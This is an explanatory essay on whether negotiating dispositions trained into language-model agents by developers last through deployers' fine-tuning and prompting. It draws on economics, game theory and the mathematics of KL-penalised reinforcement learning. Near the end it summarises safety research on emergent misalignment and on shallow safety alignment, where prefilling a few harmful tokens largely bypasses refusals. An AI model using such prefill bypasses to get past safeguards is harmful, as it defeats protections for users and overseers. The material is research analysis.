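# Do bargaining dispositions trained by AI developers survive fine-tuning and prompting by deployers?

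## The question and how durability is measured

Companies have begun to use large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, as negotiating agents. The trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms whose AI negotiators handle binding deals with suppliers. A developer trains a general model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer then puts the model to work, gives it instructions and sometimes trains it further. The developer can train a model to make concessions readily, or to cope with disagreement about what is fair. Few studies have directly tested how much of that training still affects the agent after the deployer's changes.

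Suppose a catering company buys rice through an AI agent that runs on a general model and tends to split the difference. When a supplier asks $1.80 a kilogram and the agent offers $1.20, they settle on $1.50. The caterer wants lower prices, so it could give the agent stricter instructions or retrain the model on records of tougher negotiations. Either change raises the questions of how often the agent still settles in the middle and whether the developer's original training contributes to that.

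Real agents sometimes bargain like this. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike and the buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent then suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

### What a sale divides

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, explain the economics with a bag of rice, and their numbers will do for the caterer. The buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2.00, and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Those are the two reservation prices: the worst price each party will accept before walking away. The gap between them, $1.00, is the surplus. Any price inside the gap leaves both parties better off than no deal, so the price decides only who gets how much of the surplus.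 Write v_B for the buyer's reservation price, v_S for the seller's and p for the price:

buyer's share of the surplus = (v_B − p) / (v_B − v_S)

At $1.50 the buyer's share is 50%. At $1.20 it is 80%, which is roughly what the caterer wants. Game theorists often compare such outcomes with the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. At a price of p, that product is (2.00 − p)(p − 1.00). It is highest at $1.50, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.16 at $1.20.

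An agent that always splits the difference between two offers does not necessarily split the surplus evenly, because the midpoint depends on the opening offers. If the supplier opens at $2.60 instead of $1.80, the midpoint rises to $1.90 and the caterer keeps only a tenth of the surplus.

A bargaining failure is a missed deal or a damaging conflict where both sides could have gained from agreement. Suppose the caterer's agent now refuses anything above $1.20 and the supplier's agent refuses anything below $1.40. No price satisfies both, so they lose the whole dollar of surplus. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version with higher stakes, in which two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done. Walking away is not a failure when there is no surplus to divide. If the supplier could get $2.10 elsewhere,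 for example, the caterer's agent would be right to leave.

Models as released by their developers already split the surplus almost equally when both sides know both reservation prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five such models bargain over cheap groceries under this condition. Buyers got 50% to 56% of the surplus, depending on the model, and nearly every negotiation produced a deal. When only the seller knew both prices, the buyer's share rose to between 58% and 70%, the reverse of what game theory predicts. The tendency towards equal splits therefore depends on what each side knows. It can also appear in a model that nobody set out to make fair, so an equal split may not result from a developer's fairness training.

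### What counts as a bargaining disposition

A bargaining disposition is a model's stable tendency in what it demands, concedes, accepts and refuses. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides decent evidence that models have such tendencies. It put 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each, against simulated counterparties whose hidden limits and rules of behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. Some models opened with a strong offer and held it, some opened strongly and then gave ground, and others compromised early. Style varied much more between models than it did for a single model facing different kinds of counterparty. However, all the models had equivalent instructions, so the study shows that styles are stable across opponents, but not whether they survive a deployer's fine-tuning or prompting.

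A conciliatory disposition, like that of the caterer's agent, is a tendency to make concessions and accept roughly equal splits in order to reach a deal. A fairness-robust disposition is a tendency to avoid costly breakdown even when the two sides hold different standards of fairness. A model can have either without the other. Suppose the caterer's agent considers the midpoint, $1.50, fair, while the supplier's agent considers last year's contract price, $1.70, fair. An agent that insists on equal splits may walk away from $1.70 and lose the 30 cents it would have gained. A fairness-robust agent would accept that last year's price is also a reasonable standard and look for terms both sides could accept, such as $1.60 or a price that alternates from month to month.

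*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the problem as a game in which two agents must pick the same one of two plans and get nothing if they pick differently. The first plan pays them 4 and 1, and the second pays them 2 each. An agent that wants the largest total chooses the first plan (5 against 4), while one that cares most about the worse-off party chooses the second (2 against 1). Both standards are reasonable, but if each agent insists on a different one, they both get nothing. Tossing a coin that both can see would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. That beats either plan by the Nash product, which multiplies the two payoffs (4.5 against 4), but the agents would have to agree to use this third standard.

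The remedy Stastny and colleagues tested is a "norm-adaptive" policy, one that can act on more than one standard depending on what has happened so far. It increased cooperation in their experiments, which used small learning agents in simple games and not language models. It also had a cost that they think no design fully escapes: the more readily an agent adapts to the other side's idea of fairness, the easier it is to exploit. A deployer might object to a fairness-robust agent on exactly those grounds. (Some proposals, such as surrogate goals, which draw threats towards something harmless, try to reduce the damage from conflict without asking anyone to agree on fairness.)

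Any test of whether a disposition has survived also has to separate an agent's manner (its warmth, politeness or bluster) from the substance of its bargaining (its offers, acceptances and walk-aways). In *Project Deal*, one employee asked an agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent did so throughout its purchase of a folding bike, but its haggling was quite ordinary. Other employees asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set initial asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on price.

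An agent can also use warm wording while bargaining hard. PYMNTS describes a negotiation contest between AI agents, run by MIT researchers, in which one successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to claim value. A reader of the transcripts might well call that agent conciliatory, but the prices it negotiated would be a better guide to how hard it bargained.

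Prompts that change an agent's tone can also change its outcomes. In negotiation experiments reported in *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers prompted to be angry drew steep concessions from sellers but rarely closed a deal, while those prompted to be happy closed more deals and won smaller concessions. A deployer who means to change only the tone may therefore change the outcomes by accident, and researchers have to measure outcomes to notice. The agreement rate alone is too coarse a measure. Among the models in *TERMS-Bench* that reached a deal in at least 97% of the negotiations where one was possible, Zhang and colleagues found that the average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%.

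### Where training can set or change a disposition

A model goes through several stages before it negotiates for anyone. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected set. Post-training then teaches the model to behave as an assistant, usually with example conversations followed by some form of training on human preferences. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes models built for the study using 500 billion text fragments in pretraining, 50 billion in mid-training, and 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers in post-training. The deployer may then fine-tune the model on its own data. Finally, the deployer gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights (the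 numbers that training adjusts).

Developers shape behaviour mostly in post-training, but they can start earlier, and the timing may affect how well the behaviour lasts. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that models that acquired safe behaviour in pretraining keep it substantially better under later fine-tuning than models that acquired it only in post-training. This finding is about safety, and extending it to bargaining habits is a guess by analogy.

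Some developers write down the disposition they intend. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests. This constrains how Claude treats a supplier, for example, but sets no minimum on the price it may seek. The constitution also lets deployers adjust many of Claude's default behaviours within Anthropic's usage policies, typically through the system prompt.

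Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to change the weights. The trainer collects examples of the desired output and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. The caterer might use transcripts in which its best human buyer opened at $1.05 and conceded a few cents at a time. The model learns to negotiate the way the buyer does in those transcripts. It also picks up anything else they have in common, such as rudeness or bluffing, whether or not the caterer wanted it.

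Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a score but no examples. The model negotiates many simulated sales, and the trainer scores each result and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The caterer's score could be $2.00 minus the price paid, with zero for no deal, so that a purchase at $1.50 scores 0.50 and one at $1.20 scores 0.80. Nobody specifies the tactics, and training can produce ones that nobody would have written down. Many set-ups include a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's outputs diverge from those of the starting model.

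Developers also use RL, often with scores based on what human raters approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out that raters tend to approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. A model could therefore reach deployers with a conciliatory tendency that its developer never aimed for. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested how well models predict human choices in bargaining and other repeated games, not how the models play. Models predicted better before post-training than after it in 213 of 235 comparisons, which is consistent with a shift towards behaviour people endorse over behaviour people show.

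Low-rank adapters let a trainer do either kind of training with fewer computing resources, by leaving the original weights alone and training a small number of added ones. For example, one layer of a model might be a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. The adapter adds two thin grids, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the layer then computes with W + BA. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, less than 1% as many as in W. The deployer can later remove the adapter to restore the original model.

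An adapter leaves the developer's weights unchanged, but the developer's training may still not survive, because the agent's behaviour depends on the sum of those weights and the adapter's. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) argues that adapters preserve safety training that full fine-tuning overwrites. Its evidence is weak, because the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the supposed collapse under full fine-tuning was a score of zero on a set of arithmetic word problems, which don't test safety.

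### Two measures of durability

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to bargain fairly and keeps a second copy without that training as a control. A deployer then trains both copies in the same way to get lower prices. Researchers count how often each copy proposes an equal split of the surplus.

| | Before deployer's training | After deployer's training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
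| Fair-trained model | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| Control | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Gap between them | 40 points | 10 points | |

One measure of durability is the loss in the fair-trained model, 90 − 30 = 60 points. The other is the retained advantage, the share of the original gap that remains after both copies have had the same further training. With F for the fair-trained model and C for the control:

retained advantage = (F_after − C_after) / (F_before − C_before) = (30 − 20) / (90 − 50) = 25%

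A supplier who will face the deployed agent cares about the 30% and the fall that led to it, while a developer deciding whether fairness training is worthwhile cares about how much of its effect remains, which is 10 points of the original 40.

A study that follows only the fair-trained model can report its 60-point loss, from 90% to 30%, but not the retained advantage, which also depends on the control. If the control had also finished at 30%, the developer's training would have had no lasting effect. If the control had finished at 5%, the retained advantage would be 25 points out of the original 40, or 62.5%.

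The same comparison works for instructions if both copies are given the same system prompt instead of the training. It also works for other outcomes. A test of a fairness-robust disposition would count how often talks break down when the two sides start from different standards, since equal splits could become rarer without breakdowns becoming more common.

Good controls are hard to get because outside researchers seldom have a copy of a commercial model that differs in only one part of its training. Shapira and colleagues made partial controls by pairing 120 models with their own versions from before post-training. The two models in each pair differ in everything that post-training changed, so comparing them could not isolate a bargaining disposition, even if a study then retrained both.

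Tice and colleagues did have a proper control, though for a different trait. They added documents about well-behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining and mid-training, then gave that model and an ordinary one identical post-training. The treated model chose the misaligned option in test scenarios 9% of the time both before and after post-training, while post-training improved the control from 45% to 34%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so the treated model kept about 69% of its advantage, though this ratio is rough because the prompts differed between the two tests. Without the control, the treated model's unchanged score would have looked like perfect durability.

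Each measure describes only one course of later training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that earlier conclusions about two defences against harmful fine-tuning had reversed when researchers changed the random seed, the training settings or the data.

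## Theory: why a deployer may want an agent that bargains harder

Whether a disposition lasts matters most when a deployer tries to remove it, and deployers will try when they expect to gain. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the similar question of when people gain by having someone tougher than themselves bargain for them. Their theory concerns people and firms, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy, though some recent experiments on choosing between language models are directly relevant.

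### Tied hands and hired bargainers

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the advantage goes to whoever can visibly give up the freedom to retreat. He considered sales in which both sides know each other's limits. At any price between those limits, at least one side would have accepted something worse, and the other knows it, so logic alone does not settle the price. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a bare refusal to go higher. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can then take $16,000 or lose the sale.

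Hiring an agent can have the same effect. A board might authorize its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. The principal (the party the agent works for) can also hand the negotiation to someone with different incentives. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. A price limit in a system prompt resembles the board's instructions, and a model the deployer has retrained to bargain hard is more like the insurer.

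A principal can also make an agent bargain harder by changing how it pays the agent. A seller who knew the most a buyer would pay could reward the agent only for reaching that price, which would leave the buyer with no surplus. Sellers rarely know this price and rely on the agent to find it out. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* studies how a seller in this position can use one contract to both motivate the agent and gain an advantage over the buyer. A deployer faces a similar problem when it designs the reward for reinforcement learning.

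These commitments are reversible. The seller of the house could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A system prompt is an even weaker commitment because the deployer can rewrite it in a minute, and a supplier who knows this may ask to speak to a person. Retraining takes longer to reverse, unless the deployer used a removable adapter.

Bargaining can also go wrong when both sides commit at once. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer on signing but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both may sign incompatible demands, like the two AIs in DiGiovanni's example that each lock in a demand for 60%. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) formalizes Schelling's theory and lets the parties back down if they accept a penalty. They either agree at once on compatible demands or make incompatible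 ones and lose time until one of them accepts the penalty and concedes.

### When a tougher delegate pays

In the 1980s economists applied the idea to competing companies. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) credits Vickers (1985), Sklivas (1987) and Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) with a strategic explanation of why managers do not simply maximize profit.

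Suppose two firms make the same product, and each earns 12 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. If a manager gets a bonus of b per unit on top of profit and expects the rival to make q units, that manager's best output is (12 + b − q) / 2. Without bonuses, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner offers a bonus of 3, that firm makes 6 units and earns 18, while its rival cuts output to 3 and earns 9. (The owner can recover the cost of the bonus by paying a lower fixed salary.) But if both owners offer bonuses, each choosing the best one given the other's, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5, less than the 16 it would earn if neither offered a bonus.

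A tougher agent does not always get a better result, even for the side it represents. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners reward managers in a way that makes them less aggressive, because a rival that expects high prices can profitably raise its own. The best choice of agent therefore depends on whether the other side responds to toughness by yielding or by fighting back. When the two sides haggle over a single price, the other side often yields, but it may also leave, as the sellers in *Deal Me Maybe* usually did when they faced angry buyers.

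### What the counterparty has to see

The seller of the house and the rival firm give way because they know their opponent is committed. Schelling described a commitment as a needless loss of flexibility if the other side cannot see it.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a hidden contract could still work as a commitment. If the supplier cannot see the caterer's instructions to its agent and bases its offers on what it expects them to be, secretly tightening the instructions will not change those offers. The caterer therefore does best with an agent that accepts any worthwhile price, and the supplier can work this out. Katz showed that hidden contracts fail as commitments if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent. Those conditions typically do not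 hold, and then terms written for ordinary reasons can make an agent credibly tougher. For example, a company might cap its agent's spending to limit fraud, and a supplier could guess that such a cap exists without reading the prompt.

A variation on the caterer's purchase gives an idea of what visibility is worth. The rice is still worth $2.00 a kilogram to the caterer, but the supplier's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from $1.00 to $2.00. The two sides normally settle halfway between their limits. The caterer sends an agent that refuses to pay more than $1.67.

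| Caterer's agent | Negotiations that end in a deal | Caterer's average gain per kilogram | Supplier's average gain per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $2.00 | All | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Limit of $1.67, and the supplier knows | Two in three | 33 cents | 11 cents |
| Limit of $1.67, but the supplier expects $2.00 | One in three | 14 cents | 14 cents |

The averages count a failed negotiation as zero. If the supplier knows about the lower limit, it settles halfway between that limit and its own, so the caterer loses some deals but pays less in the rest. If the supplier still expects $2.00, it holds out for prices the agent often refuses, and the caterer would have done better with the softer agent.

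Beyond some point, making the agent tougher lowers the caterer's average gain, even if the supplier can see the toughness. If the agent's limit is t dollars below what the rice is worth, and the supplier knows it, the caterer's average gain is (1 − t)(1 + 3t) / 4 dollars. The gain is highest when t is 1/3. When t is 2/3, it is back to 25 cents, the same as when t is 0.

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. They built on an approach that Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, in which people act on their preferences, but a preference spreads only if the people who hold it earn more in material terms. Opponents who observe a bargainer's toughness adjust to it, which can raise the tough bargainer's material payoff. Under a broad class of bargaining rules, the population becomes moderately tough over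 time. Deployers who keep whichever agent earns them the most would select AI agents in much the same way.

Whether tough bargaining survives selection also depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that selection eliminates all tough behaviour in this game if the proposer cannot directly observe the responder's commitment to reject low offers. In a two-stage game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost the whole surplus.

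A supplier will rarely see the system prompt of the agent it faces, but it may know which company's model the agent runs on, and it can remember earlier negotiations. Both should help somewhat in predicting how the agent will bargain, given how stable the models' styles were across opponents in *TERMS-Bench*. Future systems might reveal more. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

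### A choice between hard and conciliatory agents

Suppose two deployers have to divide 100, and each chooses a hard or a conciliatory agent before the negotiation starts. Two conciliatory agents split the 100 equally. A hard agent gets 70 against a conciliatory one, which gets 30. Two hard agents break down with probability p, leaving both deployers with nothing, and otherwise split equally. A deployer can then expect:

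| | Other deployer's agent is conciliatory | Other deployer's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is conciliatory | 50 | 30 |
| Own agent is hard | 70 | 50(1 − p) |

Against a conciliatory agent, a hard agent earns 70 and a conciliatory one earns 50. Against a hard agent, a hard agent expects 50(1 − p) and a conciliatory one earns 30. If p is below 0.4, a hard agent is therefore the better choice whatever the other deployer does. If p is 0.2, for example, the deployers face a prisoner's dilemma in which both send hard agents and expect 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each with conciliatory agents.

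When p is above 0.4, a deployer does best to send a hard agent against a conciliatory one and a conciliatory agent against a hard one. If many deployers meet at random, the share h of hard agents settles where both kinds earn the same:

70(1 − h) + 50(1 − p)h = 50(1 − h) + 30h

This simplifies to h = 0.4 / p. At p = 0.8, half the agents are hard and every deployer expects 40. Even if negotiations between two hard agents always broke down, 40% of deployers would still send a hard agent.

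A deployer that can prove it has irrevocably sent a hard agent will get 70, because the other deployer would rather take 30 than run a high risk of getting nothing. If both send hard agents before either can see what the other has done, both run that risk, as in Schelling's example of the letters.

The game also has an awkward implication for developers who want to prevent bargaining failure. Imagine that better training helps hard agents cope with each other and lowers p from 0.8 to 0.3. Sending a hard agent now pays whatever the other side does, so conciliatory agents disappear. The share of all negotiations that fail rises from 20% to 30%, and the average payoff falls from 40 to 35. A bigger improvement, to p = 0.1, would raise the average to 45. (DiGiovanni discusses a similar danger with safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that leave every party better off: parties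 that expect milder conflict may demand more.)

These payoffs are invented, and real deployers could choose something in between, but the game separates how hard a disposition is to remove from whether anyone wants to remove it. If p is 0.2 and everyone else already uses hard agents, a deployer gains 10 per negotiation by replacing its conciliatory agent. If retraining costs 1,000, the deployer breaks even after 100 negotiations, which a large retailer might reach in a day and the caterer might never reach.

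A disposition that withstands ordinary fine-tuning can therefore still disappear, because a deployer with enough at stake keeps training until it is gone or switches to another model. A disposition that an afternoon of fine-tuning would erase might last for years if no deployer would gain enough from changing it. Technical durability still matters because it makes removal more expensive. Dispositions that a new system prompt can override have the least protection, since writing one costs almost nothing.

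### Repeat dealing and the choice of partner

If the caterer buys from the same supplier every month, it has a reason to keep a conciliatory agent. Suppose p is 0.2 and both sides use conciliatory agents until one of them sends a hard agent, after which both use hard agents for good. The side that switches gains 20 once (70 instead of 50) and then loses 10 in every later negotiation (40 instead of 50). Switching has no net benefit if that side expects at least two more negotiations on average, which is the case if the chance that another one follows is always at least two thirds.

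For any p between 0 and 0.4, the required chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + p). It rises to 80% when p is 0.1, because the threat of facing a hard agent is weaker if talks between hard agents seldom break down. The supplier also has to notice the switch, which may be difficult if the new agent is as friendly as the old one.

Reputation with other parties can favour either kind of agent. Schelling used it to explain why a union that negotiates with many employers stays firm. The union can tell each employer that a visible concession would weaken its position with the others. A retailer with thousands of suppliers is in a similar position. Schelling also observed that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle than when they rest on an arbitrary number. So an agent known to insist on equal splits might be hard to push below half, and a deployer might keep that part of a developer's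 fairness training for its own protection. The deployer would have less reason to keep a tendency to concede.

Reputation rewards conciliation only if counterparties can avoid hard bargainers. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people whose preferences affect both whom they deal with and how they behave. The preferences that last in this model lead to efficient outcomes and favour partners of the same type. When people are unsure of each other's preferences, only a strong form of that favouritism survives. A supplier with many potential buyers could avoid a retailer whose agent is known to be harsh, but a supplier that depends on a single supermarket could not.

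Visibility makes toughness advantageous, but it can also protect cooperation. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) showed that if players can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. When an outcome is inefficient, a new type can treat existing players as they treat each other, cooperate with its own kind, and so do better than they do. If players cannot observe preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When p is 0.2, both sides use hard agents in that equilibrium.

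An agent could be conciliatory towards agents with the same rule and hard towards all others. With p at 0.2, it earns 50 against agents with its rule and 40 against hard agents, so once such agents are common, a deployer would do worse by sending a hard one. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that earlier work on games played through delegates proved related results, known as partial folk theorems. This is difficult in practice because each agent has to verify the other's actual rule, and any hard agent can claim to be conditionally conciliatory.

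### Experiments on choosing an agent

Researchers have begun to measure payoffs instead of inventing them. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had language models negotiate over a set of items that each side valued in its own way. They treated each model as a "meta-strategy", which turns a description of the situation into a way of bargaining. From the results they estimated an empirical meta-game, which works like the table of hard and conciliatory agents, except that the options are real models and the payoffs come from their negotiations. They then looked for equilibria, meaning choices or mixtures of models from which no deployer would gain by switching alone.

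This kind of analysis is a better guide to which agents would stay in use than a ranking by average score. A model might earn a high average by exploiting weak opponents that no deployer would keep using, but do poorly against the opponents that remain.

*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games that models play in ordinary language, describes the same choice for two users who each pick a model to represent them. In its persuasion games, the best choice depends on the role: one user picks Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other picks Mistral Large. In its bargaining games, no single model produced both the most efficient and the fairest outcomes against all the others. Outcomes depended a good deal on which models were paired, but pairing a model with itself made them neither fairer nor more efficient on the whole. These models are now old, so their rankings matter less than how the results varied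 with role and pairing.

More recent evidence suggests that a deployer can get a harder bargainer by upgrading its agent for other reasons, which may leave its counterparties worse off. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. More capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Capability gaps destabilized treaty negotiations less than they did talks over dividing items or allocating a shared budget. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve a model's results.

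Changing model provider can have a similar effect. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining between parties with private information and found that the division of the surplus varied markedly with the model's provider. Switching to another provider's model family could matter as much as choosing a more capable model within the same family. But an agent's bargaining power also depended on its opponent, so no provider's models were uniformly strong or weak. A deployer that finds its model too conciliatory could therefore switch providers instead of retraining the model, although it would have to compare models again whenever providers updated them.

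The study also found that deployers can choose how patiently an agent bargains, regardless of how much delay costs them. For example, the caterer may lose money every day that it runs short of rice, but its agent can negotiate as if the caterer could wait for weeks.

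## Theory: how further training overrides a trained disposition

A deployer that would gain from tougher bargaining can retrain its agent. If it uses reinforcement learning, a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the developer's training will restrain the agent. The calculation applies to any behaviour, but it does not explain why further training removes some traits sooner than others. Most research on that question concerns models that refuse harmful requests or turn malicious, so it applies to bargaining only by analogy.

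### A head start against a reward

RL with a KL penalty pulls a model in two directions. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the developer's model produces an output y, π(y) for the same probability after the deployer's training, and r(y) for the reward. The deployer's training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty on that movement.

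To find the best π, differentiate with respect to each π(y), add a term λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that is the same for all outputs into one constant Z, gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a belief update, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

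If there are only two kinds of offer, hard ones and equal splits, Z cancels:

new log-odds of a hard offer = old log-odds + (r_hard − r_equal) / β

The old log-odds are the developer's head start, and the deployer's training adds the other term.

Suppose the developer's model makes a hard offer 2% of the time and otherwise proposes an equal split. The log-odds of a hard offer are log(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.89. As in the earlier game against a conciliatory counterparty, hard offers earn 0.7 on average and equal splits earn 0.5. The deployer's term is this difference of 0.2 divided by β. At β = 0.1, the term is 2, which raises the log-odds to −1.89 and the share of hard offers to 13%. At β = 0.02, the term is 10 and the share is 99.8%. The two offers are equally common when β is 0.2 / 3.89, or about 0.051.

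| β | Hard offers after training, if they start at 2% | Hard offers after training, if they start at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 96% |

If a developer cuts the starting rate of hard offers to 0.1%, they become 20 times rarer, but the even point falls only to about 0.029. The head start depends on the logarithm of the starting rate, so each further tenfold cut adds only about 2.3 to it, which a deployer can cancel by reducing β a little.

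The formula also implies that the same fairness training could look very durable or almost useless, depending on how hard the deployer trains. Suppose a control without the developer's fairness training starts with 20% hard offers. The gap between the two models in log-odds is 2.5 and stays there after the deployer's training, whatever β is, but the gap in behaviour changes. Before the deployer's training, the fairness-trained model offers equal splits 98% of the time and the control 80%, a difference of 18 points. At β = 0.1 these rates fall to 87% and 35%, so the gap widens to 52 points and the retained advantage is almost 290%. At β = 0.02 the gap is 0.2 points and the retained advantage is about 1%.

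β means little without the scale of the rewards. If the caterer changed its score from dollars to cents and left β alone, the reward gap would be 100 times larger and the penalty would have a hundredth of its former force. With no penalty at all, the head start counts for nothing in the end, because, as Korbak and colleagues show, the optimum puts all the probability on whichever output earns the most. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small penalties: as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

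### What the formula assumes

The rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 hold only if the counterparty never changes. Against a hard counterparty in the earlier game, with 20% of talks between hard agents breaking down, a hard agent expects 0.4 and a conciliatory one gets 0.3. The reward gap halves to 0.1, which halves the even point to about 0.026. If 80% of those talks broke down, the hard agent would expect only 0.1, less than the conciliatory agent's 0.3, so the deployer's profit-seeking training would make the agent more conciliatory. If the counterparty is also learning, the gap changes during training and the formula cannot give a single answer.

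The example also treats a negotiation as one choice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same optimum for an agent's whole sequence of steps, where the head start can be much larger. If an agent had a 2% chance of a hard move in each of five rounds, independent of the other rounds, the log-odds of five hard moves against five conciliatory ones would be −19.5, and the even point between them would be about 0.010. But an agent's moves are rarely independent. If a hard opening always led to four more hard moves, only the 2% chance of that opening would matter, and the even point would again be 0.051.

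The formula describes where training ends up, but deployers often stop sooner. Stopping early can replace the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that explicit KL penalties often changed little compared with stopping once the model had moved a set distance from where it started.

A lower starting rate of hard offers matters more if the deployer stops training early, because RL can only reinforce offers that the agent makes. At a 2% starting rate, the agent makes about 20 hard offers in 1,000 negotiations, and at 0.1% it makes about one. In the simplest form of RL, each update moves the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the current rate of hard offers. With no penalty, an agent that starts at 0.1% takes about 18 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 2%. Many practical methods rescale their updates, which would shrink this difference.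 Making hard offers rarer at the start therefore does little to change the endpoint but may delay it a lot, which could be enough to preserve the disposition if a caterer has a small training budget.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward and usually no penalty. At the optimum, the model reproduces the frequencies in the deployer's examples. If 90% of the offers in the caterer's transcripts are hard, 90% of the agent's offers in similar situations will be hard too. The developer's training then affects only how quickly the model reaches that optimum and what it does in situations the transcripts do not cover.

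An experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) fits this contrast between RL and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained OpenAI models to give bad advice or write insecure code and measured how malicious they became on other topics. Models without earlier safety training became substantially more malicious than safety-trained ones under RL, but earlier safety training made no meaningful difference under supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that a model's initial behaviour may matter more in RL because the model learns from its own outputs. However, they used a different model for each method, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

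### Dispositions in the first few words

Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly worked this way.

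Their evidence came from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that are now old. The safety-trained Llama model began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they started the safety-trained model's answer with five tokens of harmful text, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

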